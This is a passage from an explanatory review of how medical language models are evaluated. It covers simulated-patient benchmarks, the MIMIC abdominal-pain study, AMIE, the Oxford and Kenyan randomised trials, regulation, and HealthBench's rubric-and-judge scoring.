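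Real patients also describe the same facts in very different words. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* contrasts a patient who takes "my morning pill for my nerves" with one who reports 20 mg of fluoxetine for generalised anxiety disorder. A model that performs better with the second patient would put people with less medical knowledge at a disadvantage, and there is no standard way to check for this. Many patients also arrive with their own theory. To imitate them, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* turned the 1,273 MedQA test questions into conversations in which the patient leans towards a plausible wrong answer.

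Most of these newer tests still depend on language models at every step, and many reuse exam cases. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) has 3,000 simulated patients, some built from MedQA and CRAFT-MD. In *MedPI* (2026), language models play the doctor, the patient and the judges, and the judges score nine doctor models on 105 aspects of the conversation. Johri and colleagues estimate that simulating 10,000 conversations by computer takes two or three days, while people acting as patients would need about 500 hours of work. But models trained on similar text may share assumptions about how a patient talks, so a doctor model can do well by matching those assumptions. Programs can detect some failures, and *AutoMedic* (2025) checks whether the doctor model asks a checklist of questions all at once or writes the patient's replies as well as its own.

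### 2,400 patients with abdominal pain

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, selected the records of 2,400 real patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with acute abdominal pain. The records came from MIMIC, the hospital archive that also supplied Me-LLaMA's notes. Each patient had one of four diseases: appendicitis (957 patients); cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (648); pancreatitis (538); or diverticulitis, inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall (257).

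The researchers removed patients whose history already named the disease. They kept the findings from each scan but cut the radiologist's conclusions, and they blanked out any other mention of the diagnosis. The model first reads the hospital doctor's account of how the illness began. It can then request a physical examination or a particular laboratory test or scan, and a program returns the result if the patient's record contains it. The model continues until it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In an easier version, it receives all the relevant information at once.

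The researchers could not test GPT-4 or Med-PaLM because MIMIC records can't go to outside companies. They instead tested five 70-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2. Llama 2 Chat, OpenAssistant and WizardLM were general models, and Clinical Camel and MEDITRON were medical ones.

To compare the models with people, four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full information. The doctors were also given 20 patients with other conditions, so that they would not notice that the 80 had only four diseases between them. The doctors averaged about 89 percent, and the five models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower.

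MEDITRON did as well as or better than the other models on appendicitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis, but it failed on cholecystitis. It diagnosed most of those patients with "gallstones" and didn't mention inflammation. Gallstones are the usual cause of cholecystitis, so MEDITRON identified the right organ. But many people with gallstones need no urgent treatment, while an inflamed gallbladder usually needs antibiotics and often surgery. Across all four diseases, neither medical model was significantly better than the general ones.

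MEDITRON could not do the interactive task. Hager and colleagues report that both medical models gave nonsensical and repetitive replies to the instructions, which they attribute to a lack of training in following instructions, so they left both out of all later tests. Their explanation is consistent with MEDITRON's exam results, since its best scores came from versions fine-tuned separately for each exam. The researchers also compressed every model to about 40 gigabytes to fit on one graphics card. This may have affected MEDITRON too, since compression had greatly changed BioMistral's PubMedQA score.

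### Missed examinations and misread results

The table shows the three remaining models' results in percent. The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the model received a laboratory value with its normal range and had to say whether the value was low, normal or high. For example, a potassium level of 2.9 with a normal range of 3.5 to 5.0 is low.

| Model | Correct diagnosis, all information given | Correct diagnosis, model requests tests | Asked for a physical examination | Recognised low values | Recognised high values |
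|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8 | 45.5 | 98.1 | 26.5 | 50.1 |
| OpenAssistant | 67.8 | 54.9 | 87.7 | 70.2 | 77.2 |
| WizardLM | 65.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 | 45.8 | 24.1 |

Each model's diagnostic accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points when it had to choose which examinations and tests to request. The guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably first, yet WizardLM skipped it for more than a third of patients. OpenAssistant ordered a pancreatic enzyme test for only 56.5 percent of the patients with pancreatitis, which helps explain why it diagnosed only 44.1 percent of them correctly. The models often gave a diagnosis without requesting an abdominal scan.

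The models' treatment advice was worst for the sickest patients. Hager and colleagues scored the advice only when the diagnosis was right, and compared it with guidelines and the treatment the hospital had given. Llama 2 Chat recommended removing the appendix for 97.5 percent of the patients whose appendicitis it had diagnosed and who had that operation. But the models rarely recommended surgery for a perforated bowel in diverticulitis, or drainage of infected dead tissue in pancreatitis.

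The laboratory test only requires comparing numbers, so it needs no medical knowledge. Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. Llama 2 Chat did worse than that on low values, and WizardLM did worse than that on high ones.

Giving the models more information often made them less accurate. Compared with its results on the complete record, Llama 2 Chat was 21.6 percentage points more accurate on pancreatitis when it received only the history and laboratory results, and 18.5 points more accurate on cholecystitis when it received only the history and radiology reports. A doctor can't use this to get better answers, because choosing the most useful test requires already suspecting the right disease. Removing all the normal laboratory results also generally improved accuracy.

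Part of this weakness came from the models' input limit of 4,096 tokens. The longest record had more than 15,000, so the researchers had the models summarise records that didn't fit. Newer models can handle much longer texts. The effect of order is harder to explain by the input limit. Presenting the same examination, laboratory results and scans in a different order changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18.0 points, and the best order varied by disease. Asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered WizardLM's accuracy on cholecystitis by 10.6 points.

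### Newer models on the same records

Two years later, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research*, tested newer general models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, on the same patients using a system called DxEvolve. As in the original test, the model requests one piece of information at a time, but it can also search guidelines and PubMed, and the system keeps a short running summary of the important findings. The model's parameters stay fixed, but after each practice patient it writes a note on the pattern of symptoms, the tests that helped and how to decide. For a new patient, it can look up the notes that seem most relevant.

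On the 80 patients that the four doctors had diagnosed, the best version of DxEvolve scored 90.4 percent and the doctors 88.8, a difference of about one patient. The conditions also differed, because the doctors had all the information from the start, while DxEvolve had to ask for it but could draw on notes from other patients. Still, the earlier models had trailed the same doctors by at least 16 points even with all the information, so the gap has narrowed a great deal.

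Much of the gain came from the notes. On a separate group of 400 patients, DxEvolve was on average 11.2 percent more accurate than the same models using the original procedure, and 9.1 percent more accurate than DxEvolve without its notes. But the notes came from patients at the same hospital with the same four diseases, so the system may partly have learned from them which diagnoses to expect. At a Chinese hospital, the notes raised accuracy by about 5 percent, and by 4.5 percent for liver abscess and urinary tract infection, which the notes did not cover.

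DxEvolve also ordered tests more sensibly. Its requests scored 0.89 for agreement with the hospital doctors' choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.68 for the same models using the original procedure. It also followed guidelines more closely. Newer models alone were therefore not enough to remove the old tendency to skip steps. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took the more direct approach of training models on the same records to choose their tests, and also reported a benefit.

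Some medical models still cannot keep to the format for requesting tests. Clinical Camel and the much newer MedGemma both had this problem, so Ren and colleagues could test them only with all the information supplied. MEDITRON had the same problem in 2024. DxEvolve did better than its own underlying models did when they received the complete record at once. This could mean that a large amount of information still distracts them, though the notes may account for some of the difference. A correct diagnosis doesn't show whether the model read each laboratory value correctly, or whether it would have reached the same answer if the scan had come before the blood test.

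A model tested on these records can see only the results that the original doctors ordered. If it requests a sensible test that nobody did, it gets nothing, but if it follows the same path as the hospital, it gets everything it needs. Hager and colleagues argue that the record must contain enough for a diagnosis, since the hospital reached one. That is reasonable, but the setup still favors models that work like that hospital, and an agreement score like the one for DxEvolve treats the hospital's choices as correct. Every patient in the original set also had one of the four diseases, along with laboratory tests and a scan. Patients whose pain turned out to be harmless aren't included, so the test can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm. A doctor had also already taken each patient's history, so the records don't test history-taking, which CRAFT-MD does.

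### AMIE, from actors to clinic patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a system for holding whole medical consultations. Early studies of it used trained actors as patients, much like the in-person exam that the USMLE dropped. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE matched or surpassed primary care doctors in those studies. But the doctors had to type to the patients, which is not how they normally work.

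*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) reports a pilot in which AMIE and primary care doctors each saw patient actors by text, by voice, and by video with sound. An automated grader scored the consultations against criteria written for each case. The table gives the average scores in percent, with AMIE first and the doctors second.

| Consultation | Taking the history | Observing and examining | Reasoning and diagnosis |
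|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 78.3 / 57.5 | 42.5 / 26.2 | 92.5 / 75.0 |
| Voice | 78.3 / 77.5 | 52.1 / 37.9 | 90.0 / 80.0 |
| Video and voice | 81.7 / 72.5 | 70.4 / 55.0 | 97.5 / 76.2 |

AMIE led the doctors in history-taking by almost 21 points by text, about nine by video, and less than one by voice alone. It kept a clear lead in diagnosis, but most of these scores have a margin of error of about 10 points or more, and none of them drew on a physician's judgement. Both AMIE and the doctors missed much of what they should have observed, even on video.

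Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE on real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic chatted with it by text up to five days before their visit. This version ran on Google's general Gemini 2.5 models, with no medical fine-tuning. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three physicians read the patients' records to establish each patient's final diagnosis.

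For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 cases (90 percent). The correct diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and at the top in 55 (56 percent). About half of the final diagnoses rested on clinical judgement, without a confirming test. The patient's doctor had usually seen AMIE's list, so it may have influenced the diagnosis it was scored against.

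Other physicians compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans with the doctors', without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE also tended to list more possible diagnoses, whereas the 2024 models had settled on one too quickly. The doctors had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and see AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had only the chat.

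The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, which is compatible with a true rate of such stops of up to about 3 percent. They stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. The study excluded pregnant women and people with mental health complaints. It also excluded anyone whom clinic staff had sent to emergency care, so it didn't test whether AMIE recognises an emergency. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients.

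The real patients were less predictable than actors or simulated patients. Two had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart. Patients also rated the conversations lower than actors had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest.

AMIE showed a milder form of one of the weaknesses found in CRAFT-MD. When it reached the right diagnosis, it was usually on the right track from the first exchange. Further questions improved its list of possible diagnoses in those cases, but didn't help when it ended up wrong. Its confidence grew during the conversation whether it was right or wrong, so neither the patient nor the doctor could have used that confidence to tell a good answer from a bad one.

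## Trials in which people used the models

The study of Boston patients who chatted with AMIE had no comparison group, so nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Researchers have now run randomised trials with comparison groups among members of the public, doctors working on written cases, and patients in ordinary clinics.

### The Oxford study

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read up to two scenarios, imagined being the patient, chose where to seek care and named the medical conditions behind that choice.

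The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The researchers included Llama 3 because its open weights make it a likely base for specialised medical models, and the MEDITRON team had already built one on it. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or the website of England's health service. Each group completed 600 scenarios between August and October 2024.

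Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, using UK guidance on common conditions. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a family doctor, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They also included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones. All ten were new, so the models could not have seen them in training.

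The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models, 60 times per model. The table shows, as percentages, how often each model named at least one relevant condition, both alone and in conversation with a participant, and how often it chose the right level of care when alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, mentioned in conversation | Right level of care, model alone |
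|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did about as well as the control group on the level of care but worse on conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in a little under half of cases. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both questions, which understates how much worse they did on conditions.

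Given the whole scenario, the models almost always named a relevant condition, but they chose the right level of care only 56.3 percent of the time on average (guessing would give 20 percent). A participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would therefore still often have sought the wrong level of care. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better at choosing the level of care than the people who used it.

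### Where the information was lost

On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they had the full scenario. They lost these 26 or so points because they didn't get the whole story or misread it. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in the final answers, because participants left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. This second drop is larger and would remain even if the models took a perfect history.

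The models typically suggested about two possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of their suggestions were relevant. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7 percent were relevant, so participants picked from the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told the chatbot about severe stomach pain but not where it was or how often it came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

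The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In another, it told someone in the UK to call an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In the most alarming example, two participants given the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. One got advice to rest in a dark room, and the other to go to an emergency department. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, the classic warning sign of such a bleed. That is a reason for the advice to differ, though Bean and colleagues treat the answers as inconsistent responses to very similar messages. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began, and the advice to rest was dangerous even without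 that detail, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and light sensitivity can also mean meningitis.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that this kind of failure comes from how the models are trained. Pretraining doesn't teach a model to notice what is missing from a text, and further training rewards answers that people find helpful, which may favour replying immediately over asking another question. On this view, the models have enough knowledge but don't recognise when a patient has left something out. That fits the headache case, but it doesn't explain why some participants ignored a correct suggestion.

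### Did MedQA or simulated users predict the result?

Bean and colleagues checked whether exam questions would have predicted people's poor results with the models. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios and gave them to the three models with five solved examples. For each model and scenario, they compared the model's MedQA score with the score of the people who had used it. The MedQA score was higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing the level of care. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 percent.

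The two sets of scores were also largely uncorrelated, so MedQA scores didn't predict which scenarios would give people trouble. This second finding is weaker, because some groups of questions are tiny. Only six are about tinnitus, and a score of 80 percent on six questions has a standard error of about 16 points. Because the study tested only three models of a similar generation, it also can't show whether people do better with a model that has a higher exam score. It does show that a passing score is a poor guide to how well people will do when they use the model.

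Simulated patients were only slightly better at predicting how real participants would do. The researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, using instructions based on those in CRAFT-MD, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3 percent of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right level of care or none did. Scenarios in which simulated participants more often chose the right care were only slightly easier for real participants, and there was no such relationship for naming conditions.

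### Objections to the Oxford design

Ethan Goh, a Stanford physician, points out the study's obvious weakness in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The participants were asking about made-up illnesses, and people may use a chatbot differently when they are worried about their own health. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Someone who really has the pain can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a much stronger reason to keep asking than a volunteer earning £2.25. But the participants had a tidy written description of their symptoms, which real patients don't.

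The scoring may also exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition from the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. A model that lists more conditions is more likely to be right, so part of the drop from 95 percent may be due to participants' shorter lists. This doesn't affect the comparison between the chatbot users and the control group, who answered in the same way.

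The models tested are also old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the model in the study, and that its current models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions directly address the first loss of information, but they may do less for the second, and they don't help if the model misjudges how urgent the problem is.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested how well the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 judges urgency. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied the circumstances to get 960 responses. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it rated 52 percent of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. For example, in cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing someone within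 24 to 48 hours. No real users took part, so poor communication by patients can't explain those errors.

*SymptomAI* (2026), a larger study, used people's own symptoms instead of invented ones. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chatbot to test whether versions instructed to ask follow-up questions give more accurate lists of diagnoses than one that lets the user lead. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether using one is better than searching the web.

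### Doctors with GPT-4

Doctors should be better than the public at deciding what to tell a model and which of its suggestions to believe. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 trial with 50 US doctors, about half of them still in training. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to use either their usual references alone or those references plus GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six unpublished written cases based on real patients.

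The doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and the next steps. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole answer. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent.

The last figure attracted the most attention, but it rests on three runs through six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over the doctors without it is therefore wide, from 2 to 30 points. The doctors got no training, and 29 of the 50 had used such a chatbot less than once a month or never. The study tested a model that is now several generations old, and the cases were on paper, so no patient's health was at stake.

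Access to a model can help medical students a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the right diagnosis first in 77.5 percent of their answers, compared with 32.4 percent for those without. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, no student without the model got the diagnosis right. The students probably gained more than Goh's doctors because they knew enough to use the model's suggestions but were unlikely to think of such a disease themselves.

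### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence about patients comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o checks the entry and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can ignore the advice.

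AI Consult uses a general model that Penda can replace, with a detailed prompt that includes Kenyan guidelines. Penda chose GPT-4o largely because it answered quickly enough for officers to act on the answers. A slower model would have been less useful, even if it reasoned better and scored higher on exams.

A first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in that group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried out the study.

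Kenyan and British academics then led a randomised trial. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients three and 14 days after the visit. A panel of Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted as treatment failure, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis.

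This trial measured patients' health and found no clear benefit from the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officer did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

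The raw figures show slightly more treatment failures with the tool, while the adjusted figures show fewer. The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At one, officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and the others saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the tool was common, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. Michigan Public (2026) reported the result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, which appears only after adjustment.

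The trial was too small to detect a realistic effect. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a drop in failures from 2 to 1 percent, which is a lot to expect when most patients in primary care recover anyway. A co-author told Michigan Public that a large enough trial would need about 139,000 people.

The panel also graded 2,000 sets of notes, and officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the note. However, officers could copy the tool's text into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. The researchers found no improvement in the particular decisions they looked at, such as antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs or the diagnosis of high blood pressure.

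The panel judged the advice safe and appropriate in 918 of the 1,000 red alerts it reviewed, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. But officers followed the advice in full only 195 times, and the panel judged their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 716 cases. As in Oxford, much of the good advice went unused. The researchers found no serious harm attributable to the tool, although a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm.

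Penda already had an unusually strong system of audits and feedback, so a clinic with lower standards might gain more. Other studies don't settle the matter. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) searched research published from 2011 to 2025 and started from the view that the effects of such tools on patients were still uncertain.

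### MEDITRON and use in hospitals

None of these trials used MEDITRON, and its developers' papers report no trials with patients. The kind of trial the developers called for would be much like the one in Kenya.

Hospitals run open-weight models on their own computers, and the ability to do so was one of the main arguments for MEDITRON. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European university hospital that connected Qwen3 235B, a general-purpose Chinese model, to its patient records. After a one-month pilot with 28 doctors, the hospital opened it to all clinicians, and 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations in five months. They mostly used it to find information, summarise records and draft notes. Few exam questions resemble this work. The figures show that staff found the assistant useful but don't measure whether patients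 did better.

### What regulators ask for

In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, the Oxford researchers compared medical chatbots to new drugs, which need clinical trials before people can buy them. The law is looser for software. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope, so the Penda trial needed approval from an ethics committee and other authorities but not from the regulator.

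In the United States, Congress exempted some advisory software from the rules for medical devices in 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must advise a health professional, and that person must be able to check the basis of each recommendation without relying mainly on the software. A tool like AI Consult might qualify, but a chatbot that tells patients whether to go to hospital would not, because it doesn't advise a professional. When software counts as a device, the Food and Drug Administration generally expects its maker to show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. If there is no similar device, the maker must provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness directly.

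The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, with no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The software goes in class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent body has to assess all software in these classes before it goes on sale.

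Both systems depend heavily on the maker's stated purpose. A developer that releases a model for research and warns against medical use, as EPFL did with MEDITRON, is in a very different position from a company that sells the same model as a diagnostic aid.

Neither law makes an exam score a test of safety. The European regulation requires clinical data, which it defines as information on safety or performance from the use of a device. A maker who wants to rely on laboratory tests alone must justify doing so. MedQA involves no patients or clinicians, so a score on it could support a claim about the model's medical knowledge but would be a poor substitute for evidence from use.

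## HealthBench and MedHELM

A trial like the one in Kenya takes months and thousands of patients, so developers, who release new models far more often, need a quicker test. Exam questions are a poor substitute, and two projects have tried to provide a better one. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, scores a model's replies in realistic conversations about health. MedHELM, from a Stanford-led team, tests models on many kinds of medical work, including paperwork.

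The Stanford researchers had first published a systematic review of how language models were evaluated for health care (Bedi and colleagues, JAMA, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* reports that only 5 percent of the evaluations used real patient data. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds that 64 percent concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis. Nigam Shah, a team member and chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that exam accuracy "doesn't tell us anything about what matters". That goes too far, since a model that fails MedQA probably lacks knowledge a doctor needs, but the exam leaves most of a hospital's work untested.

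### HealthBench's conversations and criteria

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI created them with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. The conversations range from a single message to several turns, and each ends with a message from the user, who may be a patient or a health professional. The model under test writes the next reply, and only that reply is graded.

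The doctors wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation. Each criterion describes one thing a reply might do, such as asking how long a fever has lasted, and is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or misleading content. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in all, or about ten per conversation.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a version of the test that anyone can run, groups the criteria by what they reward. Completeness accounts for 39 percent of them and accuracy for 33 percent. Another 16 percent concern context, such as whether the model identifies when it needs more information, and the rest cover communication and following instructions. The largest group of conversations, 22 percent, is about adapting advice to different countries and resources. Emergencies make up about 10 percent.

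A second language model, the LLM judge, reads the reply and decides for each criterion whether the reply meets it. The score for the conversation is

(points of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of the positive points).

### One conversation, from rubric to score

*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from one of the harder conversations. The user is treating a heavy joint bleed in a patient with haemophilia, an inherited disorder in which the blood doesn't clot properly. The user has already given factor replacement, the missing clotting protein, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping, the swelling is getting worse, and the user doesn't know what to do.

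Their own product, a medical assistant called DR. INFO, replied with advice to give fluids and continue the clotting factor. They list four criteria:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
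| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply earned −3 points out of a possible 25, for a score of −3/25, or −0.12. Adding a sentence at the start telling the user to call the emergency team would have gained ten points and removed the penalty, raising the score to 17/25, or 0.68. The doctors who wrote this rubric evidently cared more about the call for help than about everything else in the reply.

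Versions of the program differ in how they handle the −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues describe one that raises any negative result to zero, so a dangerous reply scores no lower than a useless one. The Inspect Evals version keeps negative scores for individual conversations and raises only a negative average to zero.

A reply can also get a middling score despite a serious failure. In another example, a patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis is rapidly losing oxygen, and the reply suggests a drug regimen without clearly sending the patient for emergency care. It scores 0.5 because it meets one of the two criteria, the one on relevance.

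### Checking the judge against doctors

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge. To test it, the company had doctors decide whether replies met particular criteria, then compared their decisions with the model's. It measured agreement with macro-F1. This choice matters because most criteria might be easy to meet, and a judge that always answered "met" would then agree with the doctors most of the time.

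Suppose doctors mark 80 of 100 decisions as met and 20 as not met. A judge agrees with them on 72 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, so its accuracy is 82 percent and it disagrees with them 18 times. F1 for each answer is twice the number of agreements on that answer, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the 18 disagreements. This gives 144/(144 + 18), or 0.89, for "met" and 20/(20 + 18), or 0.53, for "not met". Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.71. A judge that always says "met" has an accuracy of 80 percent but a macro-F1 of 0.44.

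*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes GPT-4.1's macro-F1 of 0.709 as close to the agreement between one doctor and another. The hypothetical judge above has nearly the same score and misses half of the failures that the doctors found. GPT-4.1's mistakes may have a different pattern, but a judge that scores 0.709 can still make many wrong decisions. Matching the agreement between doctors is also a modest standard when doctors often disagree.

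### Hard, Consensus and Professional

OpenAI also published two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses 34 criteria on which several doctors agreed. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that were difficult for the leading models of the time. In a chart OpenAI published with its open-weight gpt-oss models, o3 scored 59.8 percent on the full set, 92.8 on Consensus and 31.6 on Hard. GPT-4o scored 32.0, 88.7 and 0.0. Its average on Hard was probably negative and reported as zero.

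Scores on HealthBench Hard then rose to 46 percent for GPT-5, though Ravichandran and colleagues list lower scores for its successors, 40 percent for GPT-5.1 and 42 percent for GPT-5.2. They report 68 percent for DR. INFO, which their company sells.

Such figures are comparable only if they come from the same judge. Inspect Evals reran three older models on 250 conversations from each set, with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives scores in percent, with OpenAI's published figure first.

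| Model | Full set, OpenAI / rerun | Hard, OpenAI / rerun |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 42 / 39.8 | 8 / 18.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35 / 38.7 | 2 / 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52 / 46.6 | 19 / 24.3 |

Gemini's lead over Claude on HealthBench Hard shrank from 17 points to about four in the rerun. Claude's score rose by 18 points, probably because the judge was more lenient. The rerun's standard errors, about two points, are too small to explain that rise, and its use of a later version of Gemini doesn't explain a change in Claude's score.

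In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which imitates the questions clinicians ask. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* lists its three parts: consulting about patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses wrote about a third of the examples, and OpenAI deliberately included more of the hardest ones, as Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Doctors who answered questions in their own specialty, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, the product OpenAI was launching.

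The newest comparison comes from the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026. It gives these scores on HealthBench Professional, in percent, after an adjustment for the length of the replies:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 63.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 60.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 56.4 |
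| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 52.1 |

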